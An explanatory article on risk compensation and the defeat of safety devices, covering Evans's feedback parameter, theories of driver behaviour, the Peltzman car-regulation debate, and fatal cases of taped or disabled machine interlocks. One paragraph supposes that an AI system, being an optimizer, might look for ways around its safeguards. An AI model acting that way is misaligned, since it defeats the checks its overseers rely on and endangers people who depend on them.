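# Risk compensation and how people defeat safety devices

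## Risk compensation and the defeat of safety devices

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take less care when they feel better protected. It is one of two ways users reduce the protection designed into a vehicle or machine. The other is defeat, which means disabling or tricking a safety device, usually because it gets in the way of the job.

Oslo's taxi drivers are a much-cited case of risk compensation. An antilock brake senses when a wheel locks, then releases and reapplies the brake far faster than a driver could pump the pedal, so the car doesn't skid and the driver can still steer. In the 1990s, Sagberg and colleagues observed 213 taxis on their way to the city's airport. Those with antilock brakes kept a shorter headway (the time gap to the vehicle in front) than those without. de Winter (2016) takes this to suggest that the drivers exploited the shorter braking distance by driving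 closer. The study compared different drivers, so part of the difference may be due to the drivers rather than the brakes.

In August 2022, a worker at a plastics plant in Kingman, Kansas, was trying to clear a jam inside a bagging machine. The machine had an interlock, a device that stops a machine or blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds, but duct tape over the interlock kept the machine running. Its rotating bars pulled the man in and killed him, according to *Federal investigators finds employee suffered fatal injuries* (2023), a news release from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

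Safety devices are also defeated in machine shops. OSHA's *Employee Impaled in Head by Machine Part* records a 1991 death on a computer-controlled lathe. A rubber band let the lathe run with its door open, and a tool on the moving turret killed the man who was setting it up. In Britain, a machinist almost lost a finger while clearing metal shavings from a milling machine with a stick. The switch on the access door had been out of action for at least two years, and the trade-press report *engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes the disabling as deliberate.

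The Oslo taxi drivers changed how they drove while their brakes kept working. At the lathe, the safety device no longer worked, though the man may have been as careful as ever. An inspector could have discovered this by looking at the lathe door, but inspecting a taxi would have shown only excellent brakes, because the lost protection shows up only in how people drive.

With defeat, the person who takes the risk is also less consistently the person who gets hurt. Sometimes they are the same, as in a 2024 Yorkshire case. *Manufacturer fined after employee's fingers severed*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes a worker who raised a guard, easily overrode the interlock and was cleaning the moving rollers with a paper towel when they drew in her fingers. But tape used to defeat a device can stay on after the person who applied it has gone home. *Current figures on the defeating of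 safeguards*, a survey by the German accident insurers' association, DGUV, describes permanently defeated machines as especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know about the defeat.

An earlier DGUV study of metalworking plants, from 2006, broadly defines defeat as making a protective device ineffective, by any means, so that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the protection it needs. The definition must also take authorisation into account. A fitter who suspends a guard briefly and for good reason, with a manager's approval and some other protection in place, is carrying out a *bypass*. For judging a safety margin, *defeat* means making a protective device ineffective without authorisation.

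### Engineering effect and realised effect

Any estimate of a safety device's benefit assumes something about how people will use it. The *designed safety margin* is the protection a system provides if people use it as its designers assumed. A brake engineer might assume that drivers will keep following at today's distances, and a lathe designer that operators will shut the door. The *engineering effect* of a measure is the reduction in harm expected if nobody changes their behaviour. The *realised effect* is the reduction that occurs once people have responded to the measure.

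Leonard Evans's chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) connects the two with a single number, the feedback parameter f:

realised effect = (1 + f) × engineering effect

Take a measure that ought to cut deaths by 40%. If f = −0.25, the realised effect is 0.75 × 40%, or 30%. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, the engineers expected 600 and the country gets 700. The *offset*, the share of the engineering effect lost to risk compensation, is then a quarter. Other values of f give very different results for the same measure:

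| f | How people respond | Realised effect | Deaths (1,000 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | They become more careful | 44% | 560 |
| 0 | They don't respond | 40% | 600 |
| −0.25 | They take back a quarter of the benefit | 30% | 700 |
| −1 | They take back all of it | 0% | 1,000 |
| −1.5 | They take back more than they got | −20% | 1,200 |

Evans found candidates for each of these ranges, but the data were so uncertain that he mostly assigned measures to ranges without estimating f. Values very close to 0 are easy to believe where people don't know the measure exists, as with the steel beams inside car doors, which hardly any driver thinks about.

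A 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman illustrates the range between 0 and −1. A driver sat in a stationary car at a crossing on private roads while another car approached at constant speed, and the experimenters measured the last moment at which the driver would still pull across. They could set the driver's car to accelerate strongly or weakly. The stronger setting would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. If safety is measured in those seconds, the drivers kept about a quarter of the gain, and f was roughly −0.74.

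Evans admits that no study can prove f is exactly −1, since a study can only show that an effect is smaller than some amount. He puts compulsory vehicle inspection in this category because many studies had looked for a benefit and none had convincingly found one. This finding is weaker than showing that drivers cancelled a benefit that would otherwise have existed.

A value below −1 means the measure does harm. Evans's main example is a 1972 study by Herms of painted pedestrian crossings. Over five years, vehicles hit 177 pedestrians on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per user was still about double. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior did not justify. The evidence is a little less clear than Evans says, because the crossings a city chooses to paint may differ from those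 it leaves unpainted.

The evidence for an f above 0 is weaker. When the United States imposed a 55 mph speed limit in 1974, crash rates also fell on roads that the new limit did not affect. Perhaps drivers drove more slowly on those roads too, out of habit. But the limit was a fuel-saving measure that arrived amid other large disruptions, and Evans does not claim he can separate their effects.

The formula also applies to changes expected to increase harm, for which an f below −1 means that harm fell. In Evans's data, a driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to suffer serious injury or death as a driver in a crash between two large cars. Yet relative to the number of cars registered, and after a correction for drivers' ages, crashes between small cars produced 30% fewer injuries and deaths than crashes between large cars. This gives an f of about −1.2, because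 drivers of small cars crashed so much less often that they more than offset the greater risk of injury in a crash. Some of them may have been calmer people to begin with. Evans mentions a suggestion by Rothengatter that drivers who like speed choose larger cars, and f can't be used to separate that effect from a change in anyone's behaviour.

This weakness is general, because in practice people calculate f from an expected effect and an observed one, so any error in the expected effect becomes an error in f. If engineers promised more than 30% when the correct prediction was 30%, an observed effect of 30% will look like risk compensation even though nobody changed their behaviour.

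The value of f also does not distinguish compensation from defeat. Suppose a guard should cut injuries by 40%, but operators tape it open on a quarter of the machines and work exactly as before on the rest. If the machines are equally dangerous, the realised effect is 30% and f is −0.25, the same as in the road example. The remedies for compensation and defeat have almost nothing in common, so anyone who finds a shortfall has to inspect the devices as well as the injury figures.

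### Four terms that people confuse

*Behavioural adaptation* is the broadest of the terms and covers any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, whether it adds to the benefit or reduces it. For example, a driver has adapted if fastening a seat belt reminds them that crashes happen and they slow down. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes that researchers concentrate on the harmful kind, which is probably why the term is often used as a synonym for risk compensation.

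*Risk compensation* is behavioural adaptation that takes back some of a safety measure's benefit because people feel better protected. A driver can respond to the added protection by going faster and still be safer than before. Vrolix notes that the theory requires only this partial loss of benefit.

The *Peltzman effect* is risk compensation in response to safety regulation. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that American car safety standards had not reduced the highway death rate. His theory leaves open how much riskier behavior offsets the benefit of a regulation. The 1975 result was a finding about one set of records, although people sometimes quote it as part of the theory.

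Gerald Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis* does predict the size of the offset. Wilde argues that people adjust their behaviour to hold risk at a level they accept, so the offset is virtually complete in the long run unless that level changes. In the formula, f settles at −1. Evans considers the theory refuted because most of the measures he reviewed have some other value of f.

The confusion is harmful when people treat evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one. The behaviour of the Oslo taxi drivers is evidence of behavioural adaptation, and risk compensation is the likely explanation, but showing that antilock brakes saved nobody would require crash records. Even finding that f was −1 for one device would not establish that it is −1 for all devices.

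Evans would replace the phrase "risk compensation" with "human behavior feedback". He objects that the older phrase names a mechanism before anyone has shown that it is at work, and that it suggests a narrower range of responses than the studies have found. The phrase has survived, but his warning is a good one. Explaining a drop in the realised effect by saying that people felt safer and took less care requires evidence beyond the drop itself.

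### Parts that pursue goals

An *optimizer* is a part of a system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal and changes them when the design changes. A taxi driver in a hurry is an optimizer, and so is a machinist with parts to finish. A bolt is not, so engineers can make it thicker without the load on it growing in response.

Engineers do not always plan for this. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports an explanation from Ezra Hauer, a professor of civil engineering. Engineers, he says, train on inanimate matter, on loads and stresses, and can predict its behavior fairly well once they know the physics and the materials. They then treat a driver's speed and following distance as fixed too. The article adds that drivers get the benefit of going faster on the same trip, but would never notice a safety gain such as having some type of accident once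 in 150 years instead of once in 100.

People can compensate for risk without calculating. The definition of an optimizer requires only that people want something and adjust when the design changes, and they can adjust out of habit. Evans mocks models in which drivers calculate the best trade-off between time and danger, asking whether a drunk driver really speeds up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. The objection is fair, but it applies only to those models.

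Engineers of roads and factories have long had to design for users who pursue their own goals, and they have decades of records of how much protection remained once those users had adapted. Their experience bears on whether the methods that made bridges and boilers safe will work for AI systems too, as some people expect. It complicates the objection that experience with passive materials doesn't carry over because an AI system that optimizes, unlike a girder, might look for a way around its safeguards.

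### Judging how much of the margin will remain

Someone responsible for a safety measure has to judge how much of the designed safety margin will survive once people have adapted, and then keep it from eroding. The difficulty is one of timing. Evans holds that f can only be found empirically, after the measure is in use and usually with great trouble, while the decision to build comes earlier. So the work falls into steps:

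1. Estimate the engineering effect, and write down the behaviour that the estimate takes for granted.
2. Before release, predict the response. Will people notice the measure, and what could they gain by driving or working differently?
3. After release, measure the realised effect. This means allowing for *selective recruitment*, the tendency of careful people to adopt a safety device first, and counting harm to *non-occupants*: pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car, whom its safety devices do not protect.
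4. Where people can defeat the device, find out which tasks it obstructs and change the design so that they have little reason to.
5. Go on checking during operation, because following distances can shrink and tape can appear long after the first inspection.

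## Predicting whether people will change their behaviour

Nobody can measure f for a device that is not yet in use, so a prediction has to start from a theory of what drivers want. Traffic psychologists have produced many theories but seldom use them. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) cites a review of more than 1,400 papers from 1998 to 2008. Only 15% of them used any recognisable theory, and that theory usually appeared nowhere else.

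Four theories are most directly relevant to risk compensation. In all of them, people can change their behaviour in response to safety measures, but the theories differ on which measures lead to a change and how much protection is left afterwards.

### Trading time against danger

Economists model a driver who wants to arrive quickly and unhurt. Going faster saves time but raises the chance of a crash, so the driver chooses the speed beyond which the time saved is not worth the added danger. If the car becomes safer, that speed goes up. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, describes how the driver of a more crash-resistant car uses some of the extra safety to travel faster.

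A worked example shows why the theory doesn't determine how much "some" is. The numbers are illustrative, not data on drivers.

Suppose going slightly faster is worth a·s^(−g) to the driver, where s is speed, a is a constant and g measures how quickly extra speed loses its appeal. The crash rate is k·s^n, where k and n are also constants, and each crash costs the driver L. The expected loss is then k·L·s^n, and going slightly faster adds n·k·L·s^(n−1) to it. The driver speeds up until the extra benefit equals the extra loss:

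a·s^(−g) = n·k·L·s^(n−1)

Solving for speed gives:

s = [a / (n·k·L)]^(1/(n − 1 + g))

Suppose n is 4, so that driving 10% faster means 46% more crashes, and a safety device cuts L by 45%. If g is 1, the exponent is 1/4 and the driver goes 16% faster. Because the crash rate depends on the fourth power of speed, it rises by a factor of 1/0.55, or 82%. Each crash causes 55% of the loss it did before, so the expected loss is unchanged and the offset is full.

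If g is 9, extra speed loses its appeal much sooner. The exponent is 1/12, so the driver goes only 5% faster. Crashes rise by 22%, but the expected loss still falls by 33%, which is most of the 45% the engineers promised. The value of f is about −0.27.

| g | Speed | Crashes | Driver's expected loss | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +19% | +98% | +9% | −1.20 |
| 1 | +16% | +82% | no change | −1 |
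| 2 | +13% | +61% | −11% | −0.75 |
| 9 | +5% | +22% | −33% | −0.27 |

If speed is worth only the time it saves on a fixed trip, g is 2. But drivers also drive fast for fun or to impress someone, and nobody knows what g is when those motives are included. If g is below 1, the driver's expected loss is higher than it was before the device. Keeler notes that Peltzman's theory also allows for this, since overall deaths could rise after a safety regulation.

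Pedestrians do worse than drivers in every row because the device doesn't protect them. At g = 9, the driver's expected loss falls by a third, while everyone outside the car faces 22% more crashes. Peltzman claimed to find a shift of this kind in American crash records.

The model also fails to distinguish between preventing crashes and making them less harmful. The crash constant k and the loss L enter the solution only as a product, so the model predicts the same change in speed for a brake that prevents 45% of crashes as for a belt that reduces the harm in each crash by 45%. Drivers don't seem to treat the two alike. Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, found little evidence that people respond much to measures that only make crashes less harmful. He observes that the prospect of a $20 fine controls speed more than the link between speed and death does, because a likely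 nuisance influences people more than an unlikely catastrophe does.

That rule may not hold where the injury is easier to picture. Chilton and Robinovitch (2023), in *Perceived risk for falls and decision-making in riding raised ramps*, showed 17 experienced mountain bikers wooden ramps of various heights and widths. The riders' estimates of their chance of falling and of their chance of injury in a fall each independently predicted whether they were willing to ride. The study was a small pilot, but someone looking at a high, narrow plank may well picture an injury more readily than a commuter in traffic does.

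### Holding risk at a target

Wilde compares risk homeostasis to a thermostat, where the temperature setting is the level of risk people accept, which he calls the target. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), Wilde's own statement of the theory, illustrates it with an imaginary cigarette half as deadly as today's. If health is the only thing holding smokers back, they smoke twice as many.

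Four kinds of expected cost and benefit set the target:

- the benefits of risky behaviour, such as time gained by speeding
- its costs, such as fines and repair bills
- the benefits of safe behaviour, such as an insurance discount
- its costs, such as an uncomfortable seat belt

Wilde holds that only a change in these can lower the accident rate for good. He would therefore rather pay people for accident-free work than give them better equipment. He cites a review in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved safety at work, at least in the short term, but concedes that workers on such schemes under-report minor accidents.

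Wilde's theory has to assume separately that a safety device leaves the target level of risk unchanged. He defines the target as the level of risk at which a person expects to be best off overall. In the worked example, the driver in the safer car also chooses what is best overall, but returns to the old level of risk only if g is exactly 1. So people who weigh advantages and disadvantages as Wilde describes have no general reason to cancel the whole benefit of a device.

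### Drivers who feel no risk

Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala, two Finnish psychologists, doubt that ordinary drivers weigh risk at all. Their zero-risk model assumes that people drive so as to feel no risk. A driver approaching a bend has a rough idea of the fastest speed at which the car would hold the road, and stays far enough below it to feel safe. Each time nothing goes wrong, the driver learns that the speed was fine, and may go a little faster next time. The safety margin shrinks without the driver ever feeling in danger. Summala recommends enforced speed limits, because drivers can't safely learn by trial and error how fast they can take a bend.

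The model predicts that drivers will respond to anything that raises the speed at which they still feel safe, such as better grip or a wider lane. Evans describes a Swedish study by Rumar and colleagues that fits this. Cars with studded tyres took a bend on a public road faster than cars without them, and still had more grip in reserve. But a seat belt gives drivers no obvious reason to speed up if they already feel no risk.

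In Ray Fuller's task-difficulty model, drivers keep the difficulty of driving, rather than its risk, near a level they prefer, mostly by choosing their speed. Difficulty depends on the demands of driving and the driver's capability, and a driver loses control when the demands exceed that capability. In an earlier experiment by Fuller, which Evans also reports, twelve army truck drivers followed another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days, and left a longer gap as they tired. The model would explain this as drivers making the task easier because their capability had fallen. By the same logic, a device that makes driving easier encourages people to drive faster, or perhaps to do something else while driving.

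Researchers have compared these accounts by asking drivers what they feel. In a simulator experiment by Lewis-Evans and others, the computer held the car at set headways from 0.5 to 4 seconds while the driver steered and rated the risk. Drivers reported no real sense of risk until the headway fell below a threshold, and then their ratings rose sharply. Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, located each driver's threshold to within a tenth of a second. The threshold varied between drivers, but each driver's was much the same at 50, 100 and 150 km/h.

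Siebert and colleagues make a good argument that thresholds support the zero-risk model. If neither a three-second gap nor a four-second gap feels risky, a driver can't use a feeling of risk to choose between them. Drivers could still have a target level of risk at gaps shorter than the threshold, but they find those gaps unpleasant. The main weaknesses are that nobody gets hurt in a simulator and that the evidence is what people said they felt.

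Predicting how people will respond to a new device means judging whether it will change what feels safe to them. If better brakes make a one-second gap feel as comfortable as a 1.5-second gap did, drivers are likely to follow more closely and lose part of the safety margin the brakes added.

### Does risk return to its old level?

Wilde's theory makes the boldest prediction of the four, so it should be the easiest to test. Its best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Motor insurance claims fell by 40%, then returned to normal over about six weeks. Deaths also fell, but took longer to return to normal. Vrolix reports that accident rates were back at their previous levels within a year, while other accounts give up to two years for deaths.

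In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless argue for and against the theory. The case for it relies on switches of this kind. Drivers were more cautious until they found that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought.

That is probably right about the drivers, but it gives little support to homeostasis in particular, because other models predict similar behaviour. Under the zero-risk model, drivers in a strange setting would leave a wide safety margin and let it shrink as trips passed without incident. Under Fuller's, they would slow down until practice made the task easy again. The Swedish government had also lowered speed limits and run a huge publicity campaign around the switch. And driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once people are used to it, so the switch was not the kind of lasting change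 in safety that homeostasis predicts people will cancel.

The Swedish figures are more useful as a warning about timing, because anyone who measured the effect for only a month would have reported a large gain in safety that did not last.

Evans set out seven cases against Wilde's theory in 1986, all from accident data, and concluded that no convincing evidence supported it. In a later chapter, he reported that deaths per kilometre on one class of American rural road were more than nine times those on urban interstates, and that the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times the 1988 rate. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour on the road, so these figures need converting, but converting them would not close the gaps. If traffic in 1921 moved at half the speed, the death rate per hour would still have been more than five times as high.

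Another of Evans's arguments is weaker, because Wilde claims only that risk is constant when averaged over time. Evans points out that risk is far higher at a junction than between junctions, and that drivers can do little more to even this out than a pilot can to make landing as safe as cruising.

Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, responded to each of the seven cases. He argued that one set of data was in error, another case was incomplete or guesswork, and others did not account for changes in the economy or in people's exposure to traffic. He thought all seven could be explained without contradicting his theory. He also granted that rebutting the objections to a theory does not prove it, and called for well-controlled field experiments to replace endless argument over old records.

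Risk homeostasis theory holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a target level. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, but a defender of the theory can say that Americans' target risk must have fallen too. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik, cited by Vrolix, objects that the theory gives no way to measure the target. Without a measurement, a falling target can explain any improvement after the fact, so the theory makes no predictions that a safety engineer could use.

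Some experiments favour Wilde. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected highway and compared it with 586 km that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the crash rate per kilometre did not appear to fall. Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, varied fines, speed limits and the cost of an accident in a driving simulator. As Wilde would have predicted, the results published in 1994 showed that higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster without changing how often they crashed, while a higher cost per accident greatly reduced crashes.

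Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, also claim support from a simulation in which people overcompensated on some driving behaviours. This is odd support for the theory, because people who keep overcompensating are not holding their level of risk steady.

Results like these establish only that a full offset can happen, and one clear exception is enough to disprove the theory of risk homeostasis. Evans's exception is seat belts, because he puts f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2. *Do Safety Measures Really Work?* lists the assumptions homeostasis requires, which are that people have a simple picture of accident risk, detect every change in it, can compensate completely over time, and cannot be stopped from doing so. It is very unlikely that all of these hold for a steel beam inside a car door.

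### Four conditions for compensation

Those assumptions are more useful as questions to ask about one device at a time. James Hedlund took a similar approach in a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in 2000, where he proposed four conditions for compensation. Vrolix summarises them: people notice the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. If any condition is missing, Hedlund expects no compensation.

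The table applies the conditions to antilock brakes and airbags.

| Condition | Antilock brakes | Airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: will people notice it? | Yes, the pedal pulses when the system works | Hardly, since an airbag is out of sight until a crash |
| Perceived effect: does it change how the car drives, or how safe people feel? | Yes, the car stays steerable in a hard stop | Not how it drives, though some people may feel safer |
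| Motive: what could people gain by driving differently? | Time, especially for a taxi driver | The same |
| Control: are they free to drive differently? | Yes, drivers choose their own speed and headway | The same |

The checklist predicts compensation for antilock brakes and little or none for airbags. Sagberg and colleagues found a difference in this direction among the Oslo taxis. Motive and control are the same in both columns because they depend more on the driver's situation than on the device. Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to correct a skid, would fail the first condition because most drivers never notice it.

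It makes sense to consider motive and control separately. Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that people need both a motive to adapt and the possibility of doing so. A taxi driver stuck in a queue may badly want to save time but be unable to use better brakes to drive faster.

Telling people about a risk is unlikely to remove their motive for taking it. In the simulator study *Information, assessment, or decision*, feedback alone had only a limited effect on drivers' speed and headway. The researchers concluded that the drivers could recognise risky behaviour well enough but too often found it acceptable.

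One factor on Elvik's list that Hedlund's conditions lack is whether people already compensate for the hazard that the measure is meant to remove. If drivers slow down on a narrow road, they will probably speed up when someone widens it. Designers can check this before they build anything. In New South Wales, for example, cars went about 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. This figure is much better than a guess, but it's only a rough guide because wide and narrow roads also differ in other ways.

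### Where the checklist can mislead

Answering yes to all four questions does not predict how much people will change their behaviour. In the worked example, the drivers with g = 1 and g = 9 would give identical answers, yet one loses the whole benefit of the device and the other keeps nearly three quarters of it. Hedlund's conditions are best for identifying devices that need no further attention, while the rest need an estimate of the response or, better, a trial.

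The checklist also looks only for harmful changes. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe two groups of delivery drivers who met a safety goal, but only the group that had chosen its own goal also began to use turn signals and seat belts more. They attribute this to the drivers' sense of having chosen. They also report that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it kept further away from others. The mask example is weak evidence because of selective recruitment, since cautious people wear masks and also keep their distance. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* instead reports that people stood closer when the other person wore a mask, though this offset at most part of the mask's benefit.

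Designers can also watch the wrong behaviour. Some cars have a night-vision display that helps the driver spot pedestrians and animals in the dark. Issues in Science and Technology raises the possibility that such displays will prompt people to drive more often in poor visibility. The number of people hurt could then rise even if each trip became safer. A designer working through the four conditions might think only of speed and headway, and find in trials that neither changes. A trial that sets the route and the time of day would not detect the extra trips.

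People may also change their behaviour without meeting the conditions. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) found that people wearing a helmet they thought was only a mount for an eye tracker took more risks in a laboratory task.

Finally, a measure can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with feeling safe. Traffic engineers in Israel made green lights blink for their last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming. Evans reports that crashes went up. A later study, which filmed drivers at the lights, concluded that the blinking put them under more pressure to decide and gave them more chances to decide wrongly. Some drivers decided early to go, then changed their minds and braked, and the car behind ran into them. Because all four of Hedlund's conditions hold here, a designer might have assumed that drivers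 were racing to beat the red and called for stricter enforcement, when the fault was in the signal.

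## Peltzman's claim and how to test it with crash records

Once a safety device has been in use for a few years, crash records can help show how much protection it gave, if someone can estimate how many people would have died without it. Sam Peltzman attempted this in 1975 for the first American car safety standards, and researchers have argued about his answer ever since.

Congress passed a motor vehicle safety act in 1966, and the first standards under it applied to 1968 models. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main features that became compulsory in those years:

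- seat belts for all occupants
- a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash
- a windscreen that resists penetration
- a dual braking system, so that one leak doesn't disable all the brakes
- a padded instrument panel

Only the brakes could prevent a crash. The other features make a crash less harmful.

The engineering studies that Peltzman reviewed implied that 20% more people would die on the roads each year without these devices. So if 1,000 people die with the devices, 1,200 would have died without them, and the engineering effect is a reduction of 200 deaths out of 1,200, or about 17%.

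Peltzman thought this was too high for two reasons. One was that some of the safety would have come without federal regulation, because buyers wanted it. Seat belts were already spreading. By the 1966 model year, Illinois and about 30 other states required them in front seats, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

His other reason was that drivers would trade some of the added safety for what he called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and anything else that makes a trip quicker or more fun but more dangerous. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* illustrates the idea with the economist Armen Alchian's proposal to stop tailgating by mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart.

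They probably would, but how drivers react to a spear is a poor guide to how they react to padded dashboards. Evans makes a similar point in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, arguing that people would drive a car packed with dynamite carefully because death would be a real possibility, while in an ordinary car it remains distant and abstract.

### Projecting the deaths that did not happen

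Peltzman's main test used national figures and had four steps:

1. Take the death rate per mile driven for 1947 to 1965, before federal regulation, and fit an equation that relates it to other things that were changing.
2. Put the actual values of those things for 1966 to 1972 into the equation, to project what the death rate would have been without regulation.
3. Compare the projection with the actual death rate. Any shortfall in deaths is the benefit of regulation.
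4. Repeat the exercise separately for occupants and non-occupants.

The equation included the cost of having an accident, income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the number of young people relative to older ones, and a time trend. Income was included partly because people who earn more lose more by travelling slowly.

The actual death rate was about the same as the projected one, and Peltzman concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". In a passage that opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he says the result he could put forward most confidently was the lack of any effect on the death rate.

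Strictly, this doesn't mean that f was −1, because Peltzman's offset includes the safety that buyers would have demanded anyway. A driver who would have bought a belt without regulation has not compensated for anything. But in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that regulation made accidents less harmful than the market alone would have, and that drivers responded by taking more risks. He therefore attributed much of the offset to risk compensation.

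### Why non-occupant deaths are a test

If total deaths don't fall after a safety device is introduced, the device may be useless, or drivers may have cancelled its benefit by taking more risks. In principle, researchers can tell which by counting occupant and non-occupant deaths separately. Padding inside a car doesn't protect pedestrians, so if pedestrian deaths rise after cars get padding, the extra deaths may be due to a change in how people drive.

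Suppose that without the devices, 800 occupants and 200 non-occupants would die in a year, and that the devices cut an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20%.

| What happens | Occupants | Non-occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The devices don't work | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| They work and drivers don't respond | 640 | 200 | 840 |
| They work and drivers crash 19% more | 762 | 238 | 1,000 |

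The first and last rows have the same total, but non-occupant deaths are 19% higher in the last row. Peltzman reported this sort of pattern in the national figures, with some occupants' lives saved but offset by more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

Peltzman reports in his abstract, which LibreTexts reproduces, that the pattern appeared in the time series but not in the cross-section, which compared states. If safer cars were making drivers more dangerous to pedestrians, the effect should have appeared in both.

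The test can go wrong in other ways. Non-occupant deaths may rise for reasons unrelated to car design, such as a boom in motorcycling, since motorcyclists count as non-occupants. Better brakes protect pedestrians too, which could hide some compensation. And drivers may take their extra risks on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians to hit.

Small offsets are also hard to detect this way. In the example, if drivers offset only a quarter of the benefit, non-occupant deaths would rise by about 5%, from 200 to 210. A wet winter or a change in how much people walk could easily cause a rise that large.

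### Critics and re-estimates

The first detailed criticism came within a year. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), by Joksch and Peltzman, contains H. C. Joksch's objections and Peltzman's reply. Joksch thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important factors, and used some variables that were correlated with one another. When he reconstructed the time-series equations, he found them unstable and therefore useless for prediction.

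This is a serious objection because the whole result depends on a prediction. Peltzman had 19 annual figures and several variables, most of which rose or fell steadily. Many equations can fit such data about equally well but give different predictions for later years. If the projected death rate fell 2.6% a year too fast, it would be about 17% too low by the seventh year, enough to hide the entire engineering effect.

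Joksch also found that the cross-sectional and time-series results conflicted on important factors, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident records. To mock the method, he built a trend "model" of pedestrian deaths.

None of this shows that the standards saved lives, because the equation is too unstable to support either Peltzman's conclusion or the opposite one.

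Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, went further and rejected both the theory and the result. Robertson objected to how Peltzman had grouped deaths together and to his proxies for things he couldn't measure directly. After Robertson removed the proxies and allowed for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, the same kind of model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Robertson found no effect on pedestrian deaths, and so no sign of the riskier driving that Peltzman's explanation requires.

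Peltzman's conclusion was influential all the same. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, began from the observation that many researchers thought the standards had failed to save lives. Several economists then estimated the effect again:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used time series. They found some offset, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it.
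- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.
- Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, a working paper published as an article the following year, found an offset that was large enough to matter but imprecisely estimated. They expected compulsory restraints, combined with higher speed limits, to have only a modest net effect on deaths.

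Estimates of the offset ranged from almost nothing to a substantial share, and all three papers contradicted Peltzman's claim that it was virtually complete. Chirinko and Harper report that estimates vary partly because they depend heavily on the mathematical form of the equation.

Suppose a death rate falls from 100 to 60 over 18 years. Seven years later, it will be 44.4 if it keeps falling by the same amount each year, or 49.2 if it keeps falling by the same percentage. Now suppose that safety standards arrive at the start of those seven years and the actual rate at the end is 44.4. Working from the same two initial figures, an analyst who assumed a constant yearly amount will report no benefit, while one who assumed a constant percentage will report that the standards cut deaths by nearly 10%.

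Theory also gives reason to doubt a complete offset. Hedlund's first condition is that people notice the measure, and few people think about how their steering column would collapse. Belts are easy to notice, but as late as 1985 only 19% of Americans wore them. It's hard to see how drivers could have compensated fully for devices that they mostly ignored or didn't use, so a partial offset is much more plausible.

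Peltzman later became less attached to the result. In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the research "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still thought it had given a provocative answer to a good question. He said his critics accept the basic theory and now dispute only how large the response is in particular cases. He also complained that people thought he opposed seat belts.

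His summary of the result had changed a little by the time of the interview, when he said that the regulations had caused more accidents but left the number of driver deaths unchanged. In 1975 he had reported that they saved some occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths. The difference matters to anyone using non-occupant deaths as a test, because occupants benefit only in the 1975 version.

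### What each kind of study can identify

One of Peltzman's problems was that the federal standards applied to the whole country at once, so he had no unregulated states to compare with regulated ones. Other study designs avoid this problem but have their own.

| Design | What it can identify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Crash tests | How well a device protects a body in a given crash | Nobody is driving, so people's responses are missing |
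| Records of crashes only | The chance of death or injury once a crash has happened | They don't show whether people with the device crash more often |
| National trend, projected forward | The total change in deaths, responses included | There is no comparison group, and the answer depends on the equation |
| State-level panel | The effect of a state law on all deaths, responses included | It needs states that changed their laws at different times, for reasons unrelated to safety trends |

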